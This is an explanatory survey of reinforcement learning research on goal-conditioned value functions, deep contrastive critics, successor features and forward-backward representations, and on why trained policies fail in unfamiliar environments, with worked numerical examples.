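A network can learn a distance that ignores obstacles, as Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2020) found in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, first released in 2018. They trained networks on about a million recorded moves from 2,317 random 16 × 16 mazes, in which exactly one path connects any two points. The networks then had to choose the first move toward every reachable goal in ten new mazes of the same kind.

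One network received a picture of the maze with the goal marked and output a Q-value for each of the four moves. It learned values that decreased evenly with distance from the agent, as if there were no walls. Pardo and colleagues report that all their networks commonly went through this phase, so longer training might have helped.

Their own design, the Q-map, receives the picture without a goal and outputs a grid of Q-values for every possible goal. A version made only of convolutional layers, which kept the picture at full size, chose the correct move for 99% of goals. Another version compressed the picture in the middle of the network. It did better than the network with the goal as an input, but its values were blurred and it often chose wrong moves toward distant goals. Both versions learned about every goal from each recorded move, so the difference probably comes from keeping the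 maze's layout intact.

### A contrastive critic with up to 1,024 layers

More layers can also help a network take account of walls. Reinforcement learning networks that receive positions and joint angles instead of images usually have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained much deeper ones with contrastive reinforcement learning, a method from 2022.

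The critic consists of two networks. One turns a state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, the other turns a goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and the critic's output is higher the closer the two vectors are:

$$f(s,a,g) = -\,\|\phi(s,a) - \psi(g)\|$$

To train it, the algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded episode, a state $g$ that the agent reached later in the same episode, and several states from other episodes. The critic has to pick out the true future state. Its loss is

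$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one. If the true future is at distance 1 and two others are at distance 3, the critic gives the true one a probability of 79%, and the loss is 0.24. The actor learns to choose actions that bring $\phi(s,a)$ close to the vector of the goal it has been given.

This training needs no reward function, and its examples come from what the agent went on to do, not from the critic's own estimates.

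Very deep networks are hard to train, so Wang and colleagues used residual connections, which add the output $F_i(h_i)$ of each block of four layers to the block's input:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Each block then only has to learn a change to the representation, and training signals can bypass it on their way to earlier layers.

The agents controlled simulated ants, humanoids and robot arms, and their score was the number of steps out of 1,000 that they spent near the goal. Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by 2 to 5 on arm tasks, by more than 20 in long ant mazes and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself toward the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked there. With 256 layers, the humanoid learned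 to vault over a wall in its maze.

In that maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers. Only the critic was that deep, and the actor stayed at 512 layers to keep training stable. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared depth with width, a network with 8 narrow layers beat one with 4 layers eight times as wide, so the gains don't come simply from having more weights.

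### What the value maps show

In one ant maze, the agent must first walk away from the goal and then loop around a wall. Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's values over this maze. With 4 layers, values were high near the start, which is close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the wall. With 64 layers, values were highest at the goal and tapered off along the inside of the path to it.

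The comparison uses one map for each depth. The deeper agent may also have had a better map because it had explored more of the maze.

Wang and colleagues trained three networks at the same time to separate the effect of better data from that of greater capacity. One acted in the environment and stored its experience, while a deep network and a shallow one learned only from that experience. When the network collecting the data was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did poorly. Deep networks therefore collect more useful experience and also learn more from the same experience.

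The gains depend on the training method. Three temporal-difference methods did no better with more than 4 layers, and sometimes did worse. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that critics trained with temporal differences got much worse when scaled to 33 million and 139 million weights.

Depth didn't help contrastive learning on OGBench either, where agents learn from recorded data and 4 layers often gave the best results. This may be because the data didn't come from an agent that was improving as they trained. The learners in the three-network experiment had such data, and depth helped them even though they also couldn't explore.

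Later work confirms that depth helps but shows that other changes can provide much of the same benefit with fewer layers. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found gains from adding layers, up to 256, in the humanoid maze, but an 8-layer version that also learned to avoid failures matched or beat the original method with 64 layers. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with learned shortcuts between layers did as well as an ordinary 64-layer network. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that a 2-layer network matched a 16-layer one in a hard ant maze when its critic learned from sequences of three actions.

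### Joining short trips into a long one

Suppose an agent has walked from A to B in one episode and from B to C in another, but never from A to C. Combining the two trips is called stitching. Temporal-difference learning should be able to do this, because the value estimate at B includes the trip to C, and updates carry that value back to A. A method that learns only from what happened within each episode never gets an example that starts at A and ends at C.

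Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks help a contrastive agent stitch short trips into longer ones. They trained an ant in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals farther away. Agents with 4-layer networks reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest goal. But the 3-unit limit applied only to the goals assigned in training. The critic learns from every state the agent passes through, so it may have trained on some longer trips.

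In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled test, in which an agent picks up boxes on a small grid and carries them to target squares. In one task, the agent trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, then was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a deep Q-network trained with temporal differences did this almost perfectly, while contrastive learning and a similar method did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the deep Q-network's success rate fell to 0%.

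The agent sometimes carried one box ahead of the others, which produced an arrangement that had never occurred in training. It could instead have solved the task by moving all the boxes to an adjacent quarter and then moving them all again.

In another task, the agent trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three, which it could do without entering unfamiliar states. Most methods succeeded, with or without temporal differences. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than changing the method did. A network with a built-in triangle inequality did worse than ordinary contrastive learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the network's ability to represent different distances in each direction complicated it unnecessarily, since every trip on this grid takes equally long both ways.

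### Goals too far away

Even a network that takes account of the walls has trouble with distant goals, because discounting shrinks the action gap. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a remedy that treats $k$ steps as one. The agent pays 1 for each of these longer steps until it reaches the goal. If the goal is $d$ steps away, moving to a state that is $\Delta$ steps closer raises the value by

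$$\gamma^{(d-\Delta)/k}\;\frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta/k}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first factor shrinks as the goal gets farther away, and a larger $k$ slows this down. But a larger $k$ also reduces the second factor, which measures how well the value function separates nearby states. The table shows the increase in value from getting 10 steps closer when $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Steps treated as one | Goal 20 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
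|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.65 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

With single steps, an estimation error of 0.01 would hide progress toward the distant goal. Treating ten steps as one would make the same error hardly matter, but it would give the agent less information about small moves near the goal. In experiments, the best $k$ grew with distance and differed between robots.

Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore train one value function that takes $k$ as an input. A policy that proposes intermediate goals learns from several values of $k$ at once, giving the most weight to those that show the clearest progress. On OGBench, this raised the average success rate by 7 percentage points over the best method with a fixed $k$.

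### Successor features

Many tasks can't be described as reaching a single goal. An agent may have to collect some things and avoid others, with rewards that differ from task to task. Successor features handle such tasks by separating predictions of what the agent will encounter from the rewards for encountering it.

Suppose a list of features $\phi$ describes each step, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. Because the weights $w$ are the same at every step, they can be taken out of the expected return:

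$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ give the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They don't depend on the reward weights, so the agent can evaluate $\pi$ under a new reward by taking the dot product of $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ and the new weights.

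An agent stands in a corridor with an apple two steps to its left and a berry three steps to its right. The features count apples and berries collected, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent already has one policy that fetches the apple and another that fetches the berry, and each stops once it has its item. Each cell of the table gives the successor features as (apple, berry).

| Policy followed afterwards | First step left | First step right |
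|---|---|---|
| Fetch the apple | (0.900, 0) | (0.729, 0) |
| Fetch the berry | (0, 0.656) | (0, 0.810) |

If both items are worth 1, the best entry is 0.900, so the agent steps left. If the berry is worth 3, stepping right to fetch it is worth 2.43, so the agent steps right.

Choosing the action with the highest value under any known policy is called generalised policy improvement. The agent repeats this choice at every step, so it can do better than all the policies it started with. When the apple and the berry are each worth 1, the agent takes the apple first. The policy for apples then has a value of 0 and the policy for berries has a value of 0.656, so the agent turns around and fetches the berry. Its return is 1.43, compared with 0.90 for the better of the two original policies.

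The result isn't always optimal. If the berry is worth 1.2, going right appears to be worth 0.97 and going left 0.90, so the agent fetches the berry first and earns 1.45. Fetching the apple first would have earned 1.54. The agent makes this mistake because neither policy's successor features include the second item.

### One representation for every reward?

Successor features work only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Giving each state its own feature removes this limit. The successor features then become the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a reward is given only at a goal, the value equals the successor measure at that goal. Goal-conditioned values are therefore a special case of the successor measure.

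A full successor measure is too large to store in most environments. Forward-backward (FB) representations, introduced by Touati and Ollivier in 2021, approximate it with two networks. For a policy $\pi_z$ and a future state and action $x$,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,x) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(x) \qquad Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_x B(x)\,r(x)$$

The sum on the right compresses the whole reward function into one short vector. The method uses that vector as $z$, the label of the policy to follow. That policy takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The agent trains without rewards, and when it later receives a reward function, it computes $z$ and can act immediately. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward, a theorem that Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) restate in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning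 with General Utilities*.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. The wall maze has ten open cells and four actions, so it would need at least 40 dimensions. An environment with continuous states would need infinitely many.

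With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Some reward functions have a vector $z$ of zero, so the network predicts a Q-value of zero for every action, however large the rewards are, and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions.

The approximation can still be useful. *TD-JEPA* (2025) proves that, for rewards of limited size, the error in a closely related method's successor measure bounds its error in evaluating its own policies. How small the successor measure's error can be depends on the environment. *Shift Before You Learn* (Proutiere, 2025) shows that the successor measure doesn't compress well, but a version that skips the first few steps does. This makes sense because neighbouring states lead to different places on the next step but to much the same places later.

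The forward network is also hard to train because it must predict where each policy leads, while it also defines those policies and so changes them as it learns. In a test with three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that the method still had clear errors after 100,000 updates. Their simpler version, one-step FB, predicts only where the policy that collected the data leads, then improves on that policy once. On the same test, its errors fell to about one part in ten million or less.

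Across ten simulated robot domains, one-step FB did 24% better than the original on average, and it was among the best of seven methods in five of the domains. It was weaker at reaching goals. In one task where an arm moves a cube, it scored 3, compared with 30 for a method that learns distances to goals.

Bagatella and colleagues point out that even an exact representation would be limited, because some objectives, such as using two actions equally often, can't be written as a sum of rewards. The ordinary method may produce only policies that always take the same action in a given state, so the researchers added randomness to the policies it learns.

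### When the environment changes too

All these methods predict where actions lead, so they depend on the environment's rules. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained such agents without rewards on a grid of coloured cells. The agents adapted to new rewards when the layout stayed the same, but failed when they had trained on several layouts. When a humanoid trained with varying wind and gravity, its error in copying recorded movements rose from 117.2 to 132.7. Adding a network that infers the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5.

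Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, give the environment's rules weights of their own. If weights $p$ describe the transitions and weights $w$ the reward, the Q-value is

$$Q(s,a) = p^\top\, \tau(s,a)\, w$$

where $\tau$ is a learned table of numbers for each state and action. It also depends on the policy and on the rules under which the agent follows that policy.

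The researchers tested this on a 3 × 4 grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. The agent sometimes slips sideways, and every step carries a small penalty. They trained the full method and a baseline with ordinary successor features on four combinations of slip rate and step penalty. They also trained two restricted versions on two combinations each, one with the slip rate fixed and the other with the step penalty fixed. They tested all four on 620 combinations.

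| Method | Average error in Q | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Baseline, ordinary successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained with varying step cost only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained with varying slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent has to choose an action in only nine cells of this grid, so the lead over the baseline is less than one cell per test. The researchers also gave the robust method the true probability of slipping, which the baseline cannot use.

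The version trained with a single step cost had the largest error in Q but ranked second at choosing actions. A wrong step cost often changes the values of all four moves by similar amounts, which leaves their order unchanged. The version trained with a single probability of slipping had more accurate values but chose worse actions, probably because the risk of slipping into the bad exit determines which route is best.

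## Why do learned policies fail in environments they were not trained in?

A policy that plays well in training can fail after a small change, even one that leaves the rules and goal unchanged. Researchers have proposed several causes. The agent may rely on a pattern that exists only because of its own behavior, or act decisively where its training leaves several possibilities open. Its training method may make the network more likely to memorize states, or its input may represent a familiar situation with numbers the agent did not see in training.

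Researchers have tested each explanation by changing the training or the input, mostly in small games. Varied training can overcome much of the problem, as shown by a 2026 drone-racing policy that flies tracks it has never encountered. The agents below mostly fail by getting stuck, crashing or making the wrong choice, whereas others stay competent but pursue the wrong goal.

### States an agent visits, could reach and cannot reach

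*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides a game's states into three groups. On-policy states are the ones the trained agent encounters when it follows its policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are the ones it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the start.

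In the wall maze, the cells along the best route are on-policy and the dead end is off-policy. If another corridor led to the goal from the far side, its cells would be unreachable, because the episode ends when the agent enters the goal. An agent that had learned the maze's structure should still act correctly if someone placed it in that corridor.

Ordinary evaluation tests an agent only in on-policy states. Good play in off-policy states is better evidence of generalisation, but the agent may have visited those states while exploring. With enough exploration, even a plain table of Q-values could become accurate for every reachable state, although a table can't generalise at all. Witty and colleagues therefore treat performance in unreachable states as the strongest evidence of generalisation.

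They tested agents on Amidar, in which a player earns reward for each line segment of a grid it crosses for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. The game always starts the same way. They trained a deep Q-network with several later improvements, including double Q-learning, for about 50 million actions. To produce off-policy states, they let the agent take over from a human player or another agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions. To produce unreachable ones, they changed a single feature before play began:

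- They filled in one to four line segments in advance, or added a new segment.
- They removed one to four enemies, or moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path.
- They started the player in a random place.

The agent did worst with filled segments and random starting places. It mostly stood still and often died without crossing any segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left less of the board to complete.

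Agents trained directly on the changed games scored 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starts, so these two changes did not make the game much harder. The test with fewer enemies is harder to interpret because even an agent trained on it scored only 14%.

Witty and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates with the returns the agent later received. In normal play, the errors were small and about evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated, and the larger the overestimate, the less reward the agent earned. Where the agent played worst, the activations in the network's last hidden layer were farthest from those in training, so the network was probably not mistaking these states for familiar ones.

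In tests on one game, varied experience helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward when it took over from human players and in all the unreachable states. Stopping training early or using smaller layers helped less.

### How many levels close the gap?

Testing on new levels is a broader version of the same idea, because the layout, artwork and objects can all change at once. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2019 that agents had to train on as many as 10,000 Procgen levels to do about as well on new levels as on training ones.

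In many games, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on those training levels. This is unusual, since a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to a natural curriculum, in which a large set contains levels of many difficulties and skills learned on some levels help with others.

Larger networks also did better on new levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained on 500 levels, doubling and quadrupling the number of channels in each layer improved the results, while a small network of the kind common in Atari research barely learned at all. In Amidar, smaller layers had helped. A possible reason is that a large network can simply memorise a game that always starts the same way, but needs its capacity to handle hundreds of different levels. (Depth also helped the simulated ants reach goals farther away than those set in training.)

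Researchers usually train on far fewer than 10,000 levels so that the gap stays visible. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard protocol as 200 levels and 25 million steps in Procgen's easy mode, or 500 levels and 200 million steps in its hard mode. The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on how much they vary. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

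Some recent tests change only how the environment looks. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies and robot arms from clean images, then tested them with seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The agents plan with a learned model that predicts the next internal state from the current one, so an error caused by an unfamiliar background can grow with every predicted step. VIGOR trains the model to make the same predictions from heavily altered images as from barely altered ones.

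On six movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, VIGOR averaged 778 under these changes, compared with 599 for the method it builds on and 752 for the best competitor. On four robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averaged 132 and the best competitor 92, a lead of 44%. That lead is uncertain, because when the highest and lowest quarters of the results are left out, it falls to 16% and the margins of error overlap.

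### Habits that depend on the agent's own route

As an agent improves, it settles into a few routes, and things that need not occur together begin to do so. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it with a T-shaped maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one and -0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location but receives the signal only once, so it has to remember the colour.

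Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because being on the upper path means the signal was green. A network can then choose the goal from location alone without losing any reward.

To test whether an agent relies on its location instead of remembering the signal, Suau and colleagues added ice that makes it slide from one path to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still choose the correct goal after sliding, but one that relies on its location goes to the wrong goal.

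Their definition compares what an agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the network keeps. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs for the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the kept variables by hand while the rest of the state can be anything the rules allow. With only the location kept, the reward at the green goal is always 1 on the left side, but on the right it can be 1 or −1.

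Suau and colleagues trained PPO and a deep Q-network on this maze and two other small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In one of the other grid worlds, the agent fetches a key and then opens a door at the end of a corridor. In the other, a roadblock at test time forces the agent onto a row it normally avoids. PPO's score in the changed versions rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one route. The deep Q-network played optimally in the original and changed versions.

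The difference seems to come from the training data. PPO learns only from experience gathered with its current policy, while the deep Q-network also learns from older experience, including its early exploration. When Suau and colleagues cut the network's memory from 100,000 transitions to 10,000, it developed the habit too, unless it kept taking 10% of its actions at random. In the T-shaped maze, replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the habit, but random actions were not enough in the key task.

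A calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why learned policies fail in environments they were not trained in. In a version of a task with a key and a door, where the agent starts near the key, even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is at the door. Random movement therefore rarely produces the informative case, in which the agent reaches the door without the key.

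Suau argues that training on advantages can compensate for this imbalance. Suppose the critic's value estimate depends only on location, so at the door it averages over having the key and not having it. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages depend on how common each case is:

| Chance of taking the best action | Has the key at the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
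|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, the common case has less and less effect on training, while the rare case keeps a strong one. The general formula is

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a\,|\,\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability of this state and action among all those that share the representation, and $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the others.

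An agent trained on Q-values does not get this correction. In the same three grid worlds, PPO did badly in the changed versions when trained on Q-values, but did well in both when trained on advantages.

This seems to contradict the 2023 result, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau points out that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small ones large again. PPO failed the changed version of the key task with this rescaling but passed without it.

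The weighting may not fully explain the result, because in the T-shaped maze the agent trained on advantages also kept using many different routes, while the one trained on Q-values settled on two. The more varied data from those routes could have protected the advantage-trained agent even without the weighting. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments, because the three tested were designed to produce the problem.

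### Acting under uncertainty

An agent can also fail because its training levels don't contain enough information to determine how a new level works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing until a correct guess ends the episode.

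A deep Q-network learned to label pictures in a task that allowed more guesses after a wrong one. The best policy on the training pictures was to name the right label at once, and the network learned to do this. But its answer depended only on the picture, which doesn't change after a wrong guess, so when it mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the same mistake for the rest of the episode.

Suppose that, based on the training evidence, a new picture has a 0.6 probability of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress. An agent that remembers its guesses should try the labels in that order. It makes no mistakes 60% of the time, one mistake 30% of the time and two 10% of the time, for an average of 0.5 mistakes.

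An agent without memory does better by guessing at random than by always saying "shirt". If it picks label $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and that label is correct, it needs $1/\pi_i$ guesses on average. With $p_i$ as the probability that label $i$ is correct, the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

This is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. In the example, the agent should say "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%.

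| Strategy | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely label | Never finishes in 40% of cases |
| Random, in proportion to $p_i$ | 2.0 |
| Random, in proportion to $\sqrt{p_i}$ | 1.7 |
| Most likely first, without repeating | 0.5 |

Ghosh and colleagues found that a deep Q-network trained to label pictures did better on new pictures when they made it guess at random after its first mistake, or work through the labels in order. Every version performed equally well on the training pictures, so nothing in training favored the better strategies.

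To generalise the example, Ghosh and colleagues treat a new level as a partly hidden environment. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be what the agent experienced in training and $M$ an environment consistent with it. The expected return in testing is an average over all such environments, weighted by their probability:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|\mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

An agent that has trained on limited data faces an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent doesn't observe the full state, and "epistemic" means that what it lacks is knowledge. For example, a picture may fully determine its label, but an agent that has learned from a limited number of pictures can't always work the label out.

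The policy that maximises this average across environments generally uses memory, because what happens early in an episode helps identify the environment. It may choose actions that are not optimal in any single environment. In another example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. Reading the map is the best method in every training zoo, while looking through the windows of each enclosure works 95% of the time in any zoo. If the robot would misread more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows, but it would never learn this by maximising reward in the training zoos.

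A constant amount of randomness can't replace this kind of hedging, because a maze agent should act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues approximate this behavior with LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability that any policy gives each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If two policies both give "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the combined policy does the same. If one of them instead gives "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.8, the combined probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47. A penalty keeps each policy close to the combined policy.

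Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five runs. It scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, which acts at random, but LEEP's score did not decline this way.

In Maze, four policies trained without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the gain doesn't come only from using several policies. Averaging the policies' action probabilities also worked less well than taking the highest. LEEP has no memory, so it can handle uncertainty only by acting at random and can't rule out options it has already tried.

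### Memorising states through bootstrapped targets

Temporal-difference learning trains a value network on targets that include the network's own estimate of the next state's value, a practice called bootstrapping. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) argues that bootstrapping makes the network generalize less from one state to others.

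They measure how an update for state $x$ affects the error in state $y$ with a quantity called interference. If $\delta$ is the difference between a state's estimate and its target, then

$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y)$$

Here $\nabla V$ is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate. A positive $\rho$ means that correcting the estimate for one state also improves the estimate for the other. States a step apart usually look alike, so the last part of the formula tends to be positive. The update then improves the neighbour's estimate if both estimates are too low or both are too high, and worsens it if one is too low and the other too high.

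In a sequence of six states without rewards or discounting, the target for each estimate is the next estimate. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each of the first five is 1 below its target, so an update that raises them all is useful. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so the same update makes about half of the estimates worse. Errors like these can recur because the targets move as the network learns. Bengio and colleagues suggest that training therefore reduces how much an update for one state changes the estimates for others, until the network behaves more like a table of separate values.

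One study measured how much an update for one state in three Atari games changed the errors in states up to 30 steps earlier or later. With fixed targets, such as recorded returns or a trained agent's Q-values, the update clearly reduced errors in states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, the improvement was less than a tenth as large.

If bootstrapping is the cause, relying on it less should help. Bengio and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets how much of the target comes from recorded rewards instead of the network's estimates. In Ms. Pac-Man, the updates for neighbouring states were more similar when $\lambda$ was closer to 1. This supports the bootstrapping explanation for states within a game, but they did not test whether agents trained this way play better on new levels.

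Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from theory in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that temporal-difference learning makes a network fit the abrupt changes in a value function early in training, and that this reduces generalisation later. The wall maze has such a change between the cells on either side of the wall, which are worth 0.531 and 1.000. To fit both values, a network has to treat two places that look close as unrelated.

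In games with frequent rewards, networks trained with temporal-difference learning generalised less between states than policy-gradient networks, or even networks with random weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likens their updates to those of a lookup table, where changing the value of one state leaves the others unchanged.

Lyle and colleagues tested distillation as a remedy, training a network to copy the finished policy, which gives it fixed targets. Distillation improved results on new Procgen levels and made policies less sensitive to altered inputs. Copying might also help for reasons other than the fixed targets, but this result is more direct evidence about new levels than the Atari measurements are.

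Policy churn is compatible with weak links between states, because when two actions have almost equal values, an update can switch the greedy action without improving the value estimates.

The deep Q-network in Suau and colleagues' mazes also learned from bootstrapped targets, yet it generalised better than PPO. Those tests changed the agent's route through a familiar maze, and the network's replay memory contained many examples from other routes. A new Procgen level produces observations that past experience doesn't include. Training data and training targets can each cause failure, so a method that handles one well may still fail because of the other.

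### Absolute positions and distances

Whether a situation matches what a network was trained on can depend on how the state is described. Suppose the entire wall maze is moved 20 cells to the right. The best route is still three up, two right and three down. A network that takes the agent's coordinates as input now gets numbers it never received in training, while one that takes the distances to the nearest walls gets the same numbers as before.

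In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested two agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps in one room of a four-room grid world, with six runs per setup. They then measured how well each agent's model predicted single steps in the other rooms, where moving and turning work exactly as they do in the training room.

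The agents received one of three kinds of input: their position and direction, their direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each of their four sides, or all of these combined. Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the input included position but not distances, especially in the room where both coordinates lay outside the training range. The errors were much more stable when distances replaced position. Errors with the combined input fell in between, so adding distances did not stop the models from relying on the coordinates.

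The rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu ran a cleaner test by moving the original room 26 or 39 cells without changing anything inside it. The position input again did worse than the distance input. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because moving a room doesn't change any distance within it. Mesbah and Wu therefore call the distance input an optimistic reference.

The networks did not learn to ignore absolute position by themselves. One agent learns an internal representation and predicts steps in it. Linear probes could read the agent's direction or its place within the training room from this representation, but they did not always work in other rooms. The failures were largest when the input was absolute position and the room had moved.

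These experiments measured the predictions of world models rather than the returns of policies. A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a wrong action, so the experiments show a likely cause of failure but not how much reward agents lose because of it.

### A policy that races on unseen tracks

Drone racing is a demanding test because small errors at high speed end in a crash. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a single PPO policy to fly through the gates of tracks it had never encountered. They tested it in simulation on 40 new tracks, nine designed by people and 31 generated by a program.

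The policy succeeded 69.8% of the time. A version that used camera images and the drone's orientation and speed succeeded 60.8% of the time. The best earlier method succeeded 2.4% of the time, and policies trained on one track never succeeded. The new policy also flew real drones around four human-designed tracks without failing. In simulation, policies each trained on one of these tracks had lap times only 14.5% shorter on average.

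The specialists had memorised their tracks. Green and colleagues added a gate on the path that one specialist already flew, so it didn't need to change course. It passed through the gate and then crashed. Another specialist turned right after the first gate of a new track that required a left turn there, because the first turn in its training had been to the right.

Maps of the critics' values are consistent with this explanation. The specialist's critic gave high values to a single narrow corridor through the gate, while the new policy's critic gave them to a broad region around it.

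Three parts of the training set the new policy apart:

- **Many tracks at once:** The drone trained in 96 simulations in parallel. When Green and colleagues instead trained a policy on four tracks one after another, its success on each earlier track dropped to zero as soon as the next one began.
- **Realistic tracks:** The program drew a smooth closed curve and placed gates along it, so a flyable route always existed. With gates in random positions, the policy's score, which combines success and speed, fell by about half.
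- **Replacing tracks that no longer taught anything:** When the reward on a track stopped changing, the program usually replaced the track, about 3,000 times in all. Compared with never replacing tracks, this raised the score by 10%. Replacing them at random lowered it by 3%.

To decide when to replace a track, one version calculates the rank correlation $r$ between time and reward over the last 600 training rounds. The probability of replacing the track is

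$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,r^2}$$

If the reward has no trend, $r$ is 0 and the program always replaces the track. At $r = 0.1$, still a weak trend, the probability of replacement is only 9%.

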